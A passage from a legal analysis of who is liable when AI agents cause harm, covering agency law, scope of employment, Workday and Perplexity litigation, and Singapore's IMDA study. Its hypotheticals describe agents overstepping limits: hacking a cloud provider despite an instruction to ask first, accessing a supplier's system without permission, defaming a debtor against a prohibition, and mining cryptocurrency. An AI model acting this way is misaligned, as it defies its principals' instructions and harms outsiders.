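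She would have to prove that the collector did something wrong, but not that the shop itself did. Dalley justifies this by comparing the use of legal agents to a technology that lets principals do more than they could alone. Since principals keep the benefits, they should also bear the foreseeable costs. Lior explains in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) that the rule usually gives the injured person a defendant who can pay, and that it encourages employers to choose, train and monitor their staff carefully.

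### Employees and independent contractors

The first step is to decide whether the worker is an employee. The American Law Institute defines an employee as a legal agent whose principal controls how the agent works, or has the right to. The shop has that right if it could tell its driver which route to take, even if it never does. The driver doesn't need to earn wages either, because a principal can be liable for an unpaid worker.

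An independent contractor, by contrast, agrees to produce a result and decides how to do it. If the shop hires a removal firm to move its stock and the firm's driver injures a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the firm but generally not the shop. The shop may still be liable if it chose the firm carelessly or breached one of the few duties it cannot legally delegate.

Calling someone a contractor in a written agreement does not settle the matter. Courts weigh a list of factors, most of which go back to the Restatement (Second) of Agency, published in 1958:

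- how much control the hirer may exercise over the details of the work
- whether the worker has a distinct occupation or business
- whether people in that occupation usually work under supervision
- how much skill the work takes
- who supplies the tools and the place of work
- how long the relationship lasts
- whether the hirer pays by time or by the job
- whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business
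- whether the two sides believe they are employer and employee

An AI agent cannot be an employee by definition, because an employee is a kind of legal agent and a legal agent must be a person. If a court ignored that requirement, most of the factors would favor treating the AI agent as an employee. The shop can rewrite the debt-collecting agent's instructions, take away a tool or stop it halfway through an email. The agent has no business of its own, and collecting the shop's debts is part of the shop's business. The skill and tools factors are less clear, since the developer supplies the model and perhaps the servers, and nobody at the shop may understand how the model works. But an employer doesn't need to have its employees' skills; an airline can employ pilots even if none of its managers can fly.

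An employer's right of control concerns the work, such as whom to contact, when and in what words. A deployer can instruct an AI agent on all of these, even if it has no control over how the model arrives at a decision. Employers have no control over their employees' thoughts either, and an employee may disobey instructions, as an AI agent may.

The deployer's agent is not a contractor, even if the deployer specified only a result and left the method to the software. The shop keeps the right to intervene, even if it never uses it. A contractor is also a separate person or business that the injured person can sue. If the shop is not liable for the removal firm's driver, the cyclist still has a claim against the firm. Software can't be a contractor in this sense, though its developer might be if it runs the agent as a service and decides how the agent works.

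### Inside and outside the job

The second step is to decide whether the employee acted within the scope of employment. Under the Restatement (Third), an employee acts within the scope when performing assigned work or engaging in conduct subject to the employer's control. An act is outside the scope if it occurs within an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend "to serve any purpose of the employer". Because of the word "any", an employee with mixed motives usually stays within the scope.

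A shop is probably liable if its delivery driver hits a cyclist while going two streets out of her way for a coffee, because she is still making deliveries. The shop is not vicariously liable if she takes the van to the coast for the weekend and hits someone there, because she is no longer doing her job.

Deliberate wrongs can also fall within the scope of employment. If a shop's debt collector locks a customer in an office until the customer pays, the shop is liable for the false imprisonment because the collector did it to recover money owed to the shop. The shop is not liable if the collector punches a stranger in an argument about football.

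Some courts rely less on the employee's purpose than on the risks the business creates. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) discusses *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), in which a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned wheels on the drydock wall, and the ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The Second Circuit held the government liable even though the sailor had no work-related reason to touch the wheels. Sailors regularly crossed the drydock drunk, so such damage was a characteristic risk of the enterprise.

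The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999). It held a residential care facility liable for an employee's sexual abuse of children there. The abuse was contrary to the facility's purpose, but the job had given the employee a special opportunity to commit it.

The risk test has an advantage for software because a court can apply it without deciding what the software intended. The Restatement's exclusion refers to what "the employee" intended, so a court applying it to an AI agent would have to find a substitute for intent, such as the goal in the agent's instructions or the plan in its log.

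### Subgoals and prohibitions

Nobody told the debt-collecting agent to contact the customer's employer. The agent adopted that subgoal to pressure her, but it was still trying to collect the shop's money, so the email would fall within the scope of employment under the purpose test. It would probably also pass the risk test, because false accusations are a familiar hazard of debt collection.

Scope of employment is wider than actual authority, because an employee can act within it while doing something the employer would strongly object to. The AI agent that bought a plane ticket to Japan for a cheesecake had no authority to buy the ticket, but it was still shopping for the cheesecake. If it had defrauded the airline to get a cheaper ticket, a court could consider the fraud part of the same task.

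According to Huberman, Vladeck warns in *Machines Without Principals* (2014) that the agency relationship may break down when a machine decides for itself what to do. Huberman disagrees. Employees also choose their own methods and do things nobody authorised, and their employers remain liable if those acts are closely enough connected to the assigned task.

An employer is usually liable even if it prohibited what the employee did. In the English case *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival company's bus, which overturned. His employer had given its drivers written instructions not to race or obstruct other buses, but the company was still liable because he was trying to win passengers for it. Otherwise, employers could avoid liability by forbidding their employees to commit torts.

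The same reasoning applies to a system prompt that forbids the agent to contact customers' employers. If the agent sends the email anyway to get the debt paid, it is doing the assigned job in a forbidden way. The shop has a better argument if the prohibition limits the job itself, for instance if the shop set up the agent only to draft letters for staff to review, and the agent found an email account and started writing to employers. The shop could win this argument, since courts have not always agreed about human employees who take on someone else's job. However, the agent was still working on debts owed to the shop. The prohibition may be more useful as evidence that the shop itself took care.

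### A goal nobody gave

The argument that an AI agent's acts fall within the scope of employment is weaker if the agent stops pursuing its assigned goal. For example, the debt-collecting agent might start using the shop's computers to mine cryptocurrency for an account that nobody at the shop controls, and overload another company's network in the process. An employee who did this for private profit would be acting outside the scope of employment under the Restatement.

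Lior argues that AI agents can never act outside the scope of employment. In Lior's view, they cannot embark on an independent course of conduct because they exist only to serve their principals, lack true autonomy and have "excessive loyalty". This is a sound point about motives, since an AI agent has no private life to draw it away from its work. But it doesn't follow that everything the agent does serves the deployer. Training can leave a model with tendencies nobody wanted, and an agent can mistake text on a web page for an instruction. Lior's claim of loyalty is about how the software behaves, and the cryptocurrency example contradicts it.

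Under the risk test, the court would consider whether stray goals are a characteristic risk of using this kind of agent for this kind of job. As the problem becomes better known, deployers will find it harder to claim that it surprised them. Dalley's theory raises a similar question, because it limits a principal's responsibility to the reasonably foreseeable consequences of using an agent. The mining would be easier to attribute to a deployer that had given the agent broad access to its computers than to one that had given it only a list of debts and an email account.

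The risk test can also be narrower than the purpose test. Huberman describes a car programmed to experiment with energy efficiency. It starts its engine in a garage to recharge its battery, and a passenger dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. Huberman thinks this may fall outside the scope of employment because it has little to do with the usual risks of driving. Under the purpose test, it would probably fall within the scope because the car was pursuing a goal that someone had given it.

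A hacked agent raises a separate problem because it may be serving someone else's purpose. Lior would treat the hacker as the principal in that case. Hackers are hard to find, so Lior would generally turn next to the designer, programmer or manufacturer for liability, since an owner or operator can do little to prevent an attack. This assumption about owners and operators suits a factory-built robot better than an AI agent whose deployer decides which accounts it can use.

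Courts have a practical reason to interpret scope broadly for software. An employee who injures someone while acting outside the scope of employment is still personally liable, but an AI agent isn't. If the agent's act is outside the scope, the injured person has to show that the deployer, the developer or someone else was at fault, or find another rule that makes them liable. DeMott's view that the user of a malfunctioning program has no frolic defence would spare the injured person that burden, although it rests on the tool rule, not respondeat superior.

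### The missing wrongdoer

Respondeat superior makes an employer liable for a tort that someone else committed. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) describes the difficulty of applying this rule to algorithms: liability requires an injurious act, but only people act, and algorithms are not people. If the debt-collecting agent owed the customer no duty, it could not have breached one, so the shop could argue that the agent committed no tort for which the shop could be vicariously liable.

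Huberman proposes judging the machine's outward conduct by the standard of a reasonable person. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, it has driven negligently if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and avoided the collision. The pedestrian doesn't have to find the flaw in the algorithm. If a reasonable driver would have hit the pedestrian too, there is no tort and the deployer is not vicariously liable. Huberman considers this limit essential because liability for every harm a machine causes would be absolute liability, which is foreign to tort law.

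The law professor Ryan Abbott devised three hypothetical crane accidents. In the first, a human operator misjudges where to put a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by, which is ordinary negligence. In the second, the operator does everything properly but a defect makes the crane tip over, so the claim concerns a defective product. In the third, a computer operates the crane and makes the same misjudgement as the first operator. Current law treats this as another defective product. Abbott would compare it to the human operator's mistake, because the computer has taken over the operator's job.

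Critics can reply that a crane's computer is still equipment and that calling it a wrongdoer is a fiction. Huberman accepts that the label is a legal metaphor and makes no claim about the machine's mind. He proposes a category of "pure legal agents", which would not be persons but could make their deployers liable. The Restatement has no such category, so a court would have to extend the law considerably.

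The reasonable-person comparison is also harder when the software has abilities that people lack. A human collector with 10,000 accounts might reasonably overlook one payment, but an AI agent could have checked them all in minutes. In a discussion of crimes, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) suggests a standard that would account for this difference by comparing the agent to a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive capabilities.

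The article proposes to solve the missing-wrongdoer problem by imposing legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. The law already protects young children while expecting little of them, so rights and duties need not go together. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but the article argues that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. An AI agent with duties could breach them, which would supply the missing wrong. Current law imposes no such duties, and the article does not claim that its proposal should change the background liability rules for harm from AI agents.

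A court may not need a second wrongdoer, because the tool rule treats the email to the customer's employer as the shop's own. The question is then whether the shop was careless in sending it. A business that accuses someone of theft without checking its own payment records is probably careless, whoever or whatever writes the email. The answer is less clear if the shop had tested the agent thoroughly and connected it to accurate records, and the agent still misread them once. The shop wasn't negligent if the court looks only at the precautions taken by people at the shop, but it may well have been if the court treats the misreading as part of the shop's conduct. Courts don't face this choice with human employees, because under respondeat superior the employee's mistake is enough to make the employer liable.

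Torts that require a state of mind complicate matters further. If the agent falsely tells a customer that a court has ordered her to pay, her claim for fraud may fail because nobody at the shop had the required state of mind. O'Keefe et al. suggest that a court could assess the agent's own state of mind by presuming that it "knows" any information it received for the task, inferring its intent from its instructions, and reading the reasoning that many models write out before they act. They warn that this reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, so a lack of incriminating reasoning is weak evidence that the agent lacked the required state of mind.

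They also mention a rule that a company has notice of whatever is in its own records. That rule would help the airline whose tickets an AI agent bought for $9 after logging that the price was probably an error. But notice is not always actual knowledge, and a tort such as fraud may require more than notice.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the difficulty disappears once courts treat intent as a legal tool instead of a description of someone's actual mental state. Courts already infer intent from conduct, attribute it to companies and sometimes rely on legal fictions. This is a good answer to the claim that software can never meet a legal requirement of a mental state. It explains existing employer liability less completely, because a company's knowledge or intent usually comes from a person who works for it, and in the difficult cases no such person had either.

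### Treating software like staff

Lior would apply respondeat superior to AI by analogy and hold human principals strictly liable. As with an employee who has no money, a person injured by an AI agent can recover only from the principal. A principal who is liable only for carelessness has a reason to use the agent carefully but little reason to use it less. Under strict liability, the principal also has to consider whether each extra use is worth the expected cost of injuries.

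One of Lior's examples is a security robot that ran over a small child at a shopping centre. If the centre owned the robot, chose its route and could monitor it remotely, the centre would be the principal. It might share liability with the designer or programmer if they knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software.

The article supports the analogy by describing AI as an instrument that people use for their own benefit. But if every act of the software is within the scope, the second step of respondeat superior never excludes anything. And if the deployer must pay for damage even when the software's conduct was not careless, its liability is broader than an employer's. A shop owes the cyclist nothing under respondeat superior if its driver was careful. Lior's proposal may still be good policy, but it then needs a justification beyond the comparison with employees.

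Another objection is that strict liability could discourage useful software. Lior discusses Yavar Bathaee's suggestion that vicarious liability should apply only when AI operates autonomously in a critical role or is likely to impose the cost of its failures on others. Lior replies that this line is unclear, because nobody can reliably see inside the software in either setting, and that liability could discourage innovation in both.

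In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes a narrower rule, partly because some companies are automating work to limit their liability. An algorithm would count as a company's employee if the company "exercises substantial control" over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable under civil and criminal law for harm the algorithm caused, as if the algorithm were human. Brady explains in a journal's blog post that this idea of employment is functional and doesn't depend on a formal job.

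The debt-collecting agent would qualify easily if the shop writes its instructions and keeps the money it collects. The proposal also deals with the missing wrongdoer by having the court imagine a human employee in the software's place. Parties could still dispute what is "substantial", especially if the shop keeps the money but the developer makes most of the decisions about how the agent behaves. And if "exercises" means that the company must actually use its control, the test is narrower than the Restatement's, which requires only a right to control. Diamantis's later essay, *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), sets out criteria for any model of vicarious liability for algorithms and concludes that most available models fail them.

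In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that AI programs lack intentions, so a law that depends on intention could give their users immunity. They propose that courts should, where necessary, presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonableness where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly. Their general aim is that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

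O'Keefe et al. dispute the premise. On one common view, an intention is largely a disposition to act in ways that further some end, and developers arguably train such dispositions into their models. If this is right, a court could sometimes examine what the agent was trying to do instead of presuming it. When the harm was obvious, a court would probably reach the same answer by either method. The disagreement matters more when an unusual sequence of steps leads to harm that few people would have foreseen, but the log shows that the agent was aiming for that harm.

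The proposal would also make some deployers liable when an employer would not be. Under US law, a public figure suing for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. Ayres and Balkin would replace that requirement with a reasonableness standard for AI-generated statements, because software has no freedom of speech to protect and can't be deterred by the threat of liability. But its deployer can be deterred. A newspaper might stop using an AI agent to summarise allegations against politicians if one careless error could lead to damages, even though the same error by a reporter would not.

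In other cases, the proposal could leave the injured person worse off. Ayres and Balkin compare a language model that makes false statements to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist. Designers would be liable for unreasonable design or training, and those who publish the output would have to take reasonable steps to check it. If the shop and the developer had both taken reasonable care, the customer whom the agent called a thief might recover nothing, whereas she could have sued the shop if a careless employee had written the same email.

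## Several companies behind one agent

The customer whom the debt-collecting agent called a thief may not know how many companies helped produce the email. One company trained the model, another may have built the agent product around it, and the shop gave the product its instructions. She has to work out which of them to sue, and each can blame the others.

### Who controls what

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, convened more than 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives in 2026 to study this problem. An annex to its *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) lists what each company in the chain can and cannot control. The table condenses that list and adds a row for the operators of other agents.

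| Party | What it controls | What it usually cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training, default behaviour, safety guardrails, updates | How deployers use the model and what users ask for |
| Developer of the agent product | Built-in instructions, choice of tools, approval features | How far the deployer relies on the product, and the quality of the deployer's data |
| Tool provider | How the tool works, its security, who may connect to it | When the agent calls the tool, and why |
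| Host that runs the agent for others | Daily settings, approval thresholds, logs, power to pause | The behaviour of the underlying model |
| Deployer | Goal, standing instructions, permissions, credentials, human checks | Design flaws in a product it bought |
| User | Requests, information supplied, any approvals the product asks for | Design flaws and outages |
| Operator of another agent | That agent's instructions, tools and limits | What the first agent asks for and does with the answer |

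The same company often appears in several rows. Several parties may be able to stop the agent. The shop can withdraw the agent's credentials, a host can pause the run, and a developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, though not to one that customers have downloaded.

No single party controls the whole act. Suppose the shop told the agent to press debtors firmly, the host switched off approval for outgoing emails, and the developer replaced the model with a more persistent one the week before. If any one of them had decided differently, the email might not have gone out.

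### Shadow principals

In agency law, the shop resembles a principal, but the developer has no obvious role. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that this is a serious gap. Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they have "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025) had used the term a few months earlier, in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, for a wider group that included platforms and advertisers.

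Suppose a shop asks its agent to find the cheapest printer, but the developer has trained the model to favour stores that pay the developer a commission. The shop may overpay and never discover why. If a person buying for the shop secretly took such commissions, the shop could sue them for disloyalty. But software owes no duty of loyalty, and the developer may not owe one either, because it may never have agreed to act for the shop.

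The opposing view is that the deployer's choice to use the agent is enough to make it responsible for what the agent does. The court in Hamm took roughly this position when it held the clinic responsible for a chatbot that another firm had built. This is a good rule for an injured outsider, because she can usually identify the business she dealt with and doesn't have to prove whose influence produced a particular sentence. But it doesn't exclude the developer from responsibility or determine which company should ultimately bear the loss.

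Influence alone doesn't make anyone a principal. A business school shapes how its graduates negotiate for decades, but nobody treats their deals as the school's. A developer differs from the school because it can change every copy of a hosted model overnight, after deployers have chosen it. Lee's argument is strongest when the developer uses that control to update the model or secretly steer it. The argument gives little reason to excuse the deployer, and Lee proposes adapting agency law to include developers rather than abandoning it.

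### Mobley v. Workday

In one pending US case, a software vendor may be a legal agent. Workday sells employers software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that the software is more likely to reject people who are African American, over 40 or disabled. Workday wasn't the employer for the jobs he wanted, and the discrimination statutes are aimed mainly at employers. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), he therefore argued that Workday was an employment agency or, alternatively, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers.

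The Northern District of California dismissed his complaint but let him amend it, and in July 2024 it allowed claims to proceed on the agent theory. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court relied heavily on how much the software automated and decided. A vendor whose software only applied a filter set by the employer, such as requiring a driving licence, would have a better defence.

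The legal agent here is Workday, the company, and its software is a tool. The software's autonomy strengthens the case against Workday, because the more the software decides, the more the employer appears to have delegated to the company. Agency claims usually seek to hold a principal liable for its agent's actions, but federal discrimination law includes an employer's agents in its definition of "employer", so Mobley can use the agency relationship to sue Workday itself. That definition doesn't apply to contract or patent disputes.

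In May 2025 the court conditionally certified the age claim as a collective action, which lets Mobley notify other applicants and invite them to join. Workday had objected that the tools might affect applicants differently from one employer to the next, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The court rejected the objection because Mobley had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system.

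In January 2026, Workday challenged the age claim itself, the trade publication HR Dive reports. It argued that the age discrimination statute doesn't let applicants sue over disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Two federal appeals courts had already read the statute that way. The court ruled on a motion to dismiss parts of the complaint on 6 March, and the employment lawyer Heather Bussing sums up the effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The court again ruled on a motion to dismiss in June, but a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris notes that this was not a final ruling on the merits. Mobley has yet to prove that the software discriminated or that Workday was the employers' agent.

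Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that the company providing an AI shopping assistant could be the customer's legal agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

When an AI agent enters a website with a user's login, the one legally entering could be either the user or the agent's developer. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been disputing this since November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and has an assistant that can shop. If a user asks the assistant for something on Amazon, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

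According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use Amazon's store, and Perplexity declined to add a label that would let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the store while the case continued, though the judge thought it was a close question.

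On appeal, Perplexity argued that none of its computers had connected to Amazon's, and that any intent to enter a password-protected page was the user's. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were not passive if they sent the assistant instructions for what to do on those pages.

The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August. As Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains, the judges first found that only the browser communicated with Amazon's servers. They then found that the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and rejected the idea that Perplexity used the assistant as its own tool to gain access. The assistant itself could not be what gained access, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) refers to access by a person. Because the CFAA also carries criminal penalties, the judges resolved doubts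 against liability, and they worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals.

The judges had to distinguish an earlier Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, a company that collected data from Facebook with its users' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, says the main difference is that in the new case the users reached the website's computers, through their own machines.

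This applies the tool rule in the developer's favour by treating the assistant as the user's tool rather than the developer's. But that distinction depends on where the browser runs. If Perplexity ran the same browser in its own data centre, its computers would contact Amazon directly, even if the user typed the same request and the model chose the same clicks. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their tools visit. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that courts will examine what each provider does for its users, and that a provider that does too much will cross an "undefined and currently invisible line".

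The judges limited the ruling to "access" under the anti-hacking statute, as applied to this assistant on this record, and left tort claims open. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. A customer may therefore breach a contract by using an assistant even if its developer has done nothing wrong.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. A software trade association supported the request and complained that the judges had disregarded evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September and left the ruling in place.

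The case has returned to the district court. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon had just started blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin says both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

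### A patented method on two companies' computers

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would not necessarily protect a developer in a patent case, where the question is who performed each claimed step, not who gained entry to a computer. Perplexity's servers direct software on someone else's machine. SiRF's software did something close to that, and the Federal Circuit treated it as SiRF's own performance.

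Suppose a patented debt-collection method consists of retrieving a customer's payment record, calculating an instalment plan, sending the offer and charging the first instalment. The shop's systems perform every step except the calculation, which a model does on the developer's servers.

If the shop rents a bare server and runs its own copy of the model there, the calculation is probably the shop's act, just as driving a rented van would be. That is harder to say when the developer hosts, maintains and can replace the model. The answer may then depend on the wording of the claim. A shop that sends a request and gets a plan back has performed a step of "obtaining" a plan, but a step of "calculating" one was more plausibly performed by the developer.

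The patent owner would then need to attribute the calculation to the shop. The developer has contracted to process the shop's requests, but standard terms are unlikely to oblige it to perform this calculation, and the shop can argue that the arrangement is an arm's-length purchase. Under the conditioning test, the shop's instructions could easily set the manner of the step, for instance by requiring six equal payments. It is harder to prove that the shop made a benefit depend on the step. If the developer charges by the amount of text its model processes, it gets paid whether or not that text contains an instalment plan.

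To sue the developer instead, the patent owner must attribute the shop's steps to the developer. After *Ericsson*, supplying software that can perform a method is not enough. The patent owner would have a better case if the developer sold a debt-collection product that released a plan only to shops that charged the first instalment in a prescribed way. The developer would then be setting conditions much as Limelight did, which the seller of a general-purpose model does not do.

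There might therefore be no direct infringement by either company, and without direct infringement nobody can be liable for inducing it. Joint enterprise would rarely change this result, because it requires an equal right of control, which a customer on standard terms lacks.

The location of the servers can also matter. In *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005), a dispute over BlackBerry email, the Federal Circuit held that using a patented method infringes in the United States only if every step takes place there. BlackBerry's relay was in Canada. If the developer calculates the instalment plan in Ireland, attributing that step to the shop won't make the shop liable for using the method. A claim to a system may still succeed, because the court held that BlackBerry's customers used the whole system in the United States, where they controlled it and benefited from it.

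### What the companies can settle by contract

The shop and the developer can agree in advance on who will pay if a patent owner sues, and on spending limits, record-keeping and notice of model updates. IMDA gives the example of a company that lets agents buy goods and has staff review the purchases once a week; the company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within that week.

Such terms generally bind only those who agreed to them. If the shop is liable to the customer it called a thief, she can recover from the shop even if the developer promised to cover the shop's losses. The shop must then pursue the developer, and it bears the loss if the developer can't pay. The two companies also can't make a patent owner accept their view of who performed a step.

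The companies' contract can still affect the outsider's case by changing the facts. A clause that requires the developer to calculate instalment plans would help a patent owner attribute that step to the shop. A clause that lets the shop direct how the developer's staff run the agent would be evidence of control. Companies can therefore create grounds for attribution by contract more easily than they can remove them.

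Stronger parties tend to write terms that leave the risk with weaker ones. In a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect users' passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Amazon was not neutral, but IMDA's working group also worried about this pattern. If every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, the end user bears the risk. Singapore, like some other places, has statutes that restrict disclaimers, and the group wanted further study of what the limits should be.

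### Singapore's analysis

IMDA's group worked through a case in which contracts could not help the injured parties. Alice uses a personal assistant sold by Company Y, whose terms make her responsible for whatever it does. She has told it to ask before taking any high-impact action. It has to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight, but the document with her card details is on the servers of a cloud provider, Z, which are down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the servers without asking her. The hack causes further downtime for Z and makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. In its written reasoning, the agent classifies the hack as high-impact but predicts that Alice will be asleep and the class will fill up.

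The group briefly considered whether agency or attribution rules could make someone responsible for the agent's act, then chose to concentrate on contract and tort. Under the tort of negligence, it looked at what each party controlled and what reasonable care would have required within that area:

- The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could have disclosed known weaknesses.
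- The browser tool worked as its provider intended, so the provider's responsibility might depend on whether it should have blocked the route the agent took, such as a website known to be harmful.
- Company Y could have tested the agent for unsafe behaviour and built in human approvals.
- Alice had already told the agent to ask. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user" and doubted that such a user should have to watch a general-purpose agent constantly.

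This method suits cases where no party controls the whole act, because several companies can be at fault for different failures. It helps Z less, because Z would have to prove who did what inside systems it can't inspect. Z might also fail to establish that Y owed it a duty of care, since that duty would extend to everyone the agent might affect.

The members disagreed about how an agent's unexpected behavior affects liability. Negligence law generally requires only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the way it happened, so some members thought that an unexpected method need not prevent liability. Others went further, saying that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so companies that use them accept that risk. But the group accepted that the hack might happen even if every company took reasonable care, in which case nobody would be at fault for the harm to Z.

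The group discussed strict liability for such cases, under which the developer, the provider and the deployer could share responsibility and one of them might pay the victim first. Critics within it feared open-ended liability that treated careful and careless companies alike. Singapore's existing product liability rules are narrow and, unlike the EU's new ones, don't cover losses from AI. Most members thought contract and negligence law could, with some adaptation, handle many cases. The paper makes no policy recommendations. The group included employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google, although IMDA says the views are not those of the members' institutions.

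The group decided to treat Alice as a user, not a deployer, even though she set the agent's goal and limits. A US court following *Amazon v. Perplexity* might give her less protection. If the agent ran in a browser on her own computer, she could count as the person who accessed Z's servers. She would probably still have a defence, because the anti-hacking statute requires intentional access and she had told the agent to ask her first.

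## The tests applied to an agent that chooses its own subgoals

Alice had told her agent to ask before doing anything drastic, but a business may give its agent only a target. The agent may then take several actions in one afternoon that fall under different areas of law.

Suppose an online furniture retailer tells its AI agent to cut late deliveries. The agent runs on the retailer's own servers. It can see where the vans are, write to customers, order and pay for services, and use a web browser. Without any prompting, it does four things:

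- It tracks the vans, predicts which parcels will be late and works out where each one could move to a faster vehicle. These are three of the four steps in a patented rerouting method.
- The remaining step is to move the parcel to the faster vehicle. The retailer has no van nearby, so the agent hires an outside carrier. It tells the carrier that the retailer will pay once a driver has collected the parcel from a named car park before 4 p.m.
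- It promises a customer $60 back on a $200 table if she accepts delivery on Friday instead of Wednesday. A table due on Friday isn't late on Thursday.
- It enters a supplier's stock system, which the retailer has no permission to use, to find out when some missing chairs will arrive.

The agent behaves identically in both set-ups. In the reviewed set-up, a manager approves the agent's plan before it starts, and the software logs every step. The plan describes all four acts, but the entry about the supplier reads only "get stock dates from the supplier's system". In the bare-goal set-up, the manager types the goal, connects the accounts and never checks on the agent again, and the software keeps no log.

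| Act | Reviewed set-up | Bare-goal set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Three patented steps | The retailer's own steps, and the log proves them | The retailer's own steps, but harder to prove |
| Carrier's handover | Probably counts as the retailer's step, which completes the infringement | Probably the same, though the retailer has one more argument |
| Refund promise | Binding, because the manager approved it | Probably binding, unless the customer had reason to doubt it |
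| Supplier's system | The retailer's act; liability may depend on what the manager knew | The retailer's act, but a claim that requires intent may fail |

The three patented steps count as the retailer's under the tool rule because no other person took part in them. The manager's approval makes no difference, since direct infringement doesn't depend on knowledge or intent. The steps are harder to prove because outsiders can't see the agent predict a delay. Without a log, the patent owner would have to reconstruct them from van records and the pattern of handovers.

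The carrier is a separate company, so the patent owner needs a reason to attribute the handover to the retailer. The conditioning test is probably met, because the agent made payment depend on the collection and set the place and deadline. If the retailer gave the agent only a goal, it can also argue that nobody at the company decided to impose those terms, but that argument is as weak here as it was for the shop and its couriers.

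Whether the retailer is liable depends on how closely the agent controlled the carrier, regardless of how closely the retailer controlled the agent, so the wording of the order matters more than the manager's approval. If the agent had booked an ordinary same-day collection and let the carrier choose the time and place, the retailer would have a good defence even if the manager had read and approved the booking.

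The customer receives the same email in both set-ups and cannot tell whether a manager saw it. A $60 refund for a two-day delay is generous but believable. She would have more trouble enforcing a promise of $6,000. The retailer may complain that it wanted faster deliveries, not later deadlines, but it expressed its goal poorly, and the customer never saw that goal.

The set-ups produce different results mainly for the agent's entry into the supplier's system. The retailer's own computers made the connection, so the entry is likely to count as the retailer's act under either set-up. But the federal anti-hacking statute requires intentional access. In the reviewed set-up, a manager at least meant the agent to use the system. The supplier has a strong claim if the manager also knew that the retailer had no permission, and a weaker one if the manager assumed that the retailer had an account.

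If the retailer gave the agent only a goal, no person there intended any access. The supplier would have to persuade a court to find intent in the agent's own conduct, or claim that the retailer was careless to give the agent a browser without setting limits. A log can also help the retailer if it shows that the manager deleted the entry about the supplier and the agent went ahead anyway, because that is good evidence that nobody intended the access.

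### Control over the goal, the plan or the step

The manager in the reviewed set-up has far more actual control than the manager who types a goal and leaves. The law still treats three of the four acts much the same in both set-ups, because most of the rules don't depend on how much control the deployer used.

A deployer can control the goal ("cut late deliveries"), the plan (the list of subgoals) or each step (a particular message or payment). If a court required control over each step, the retailer that gave its agent only a goal would be responsible for almost nothing the agent did. If control over the goal were enough, both retailers would be responsible for everything their agents did to speed up deliveries. A test based on control over the plan would fall between these two, but it would be awkward to apply to the agent's use of the supplier's system, because the manager approved getting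 the dates but not getting them without permission.

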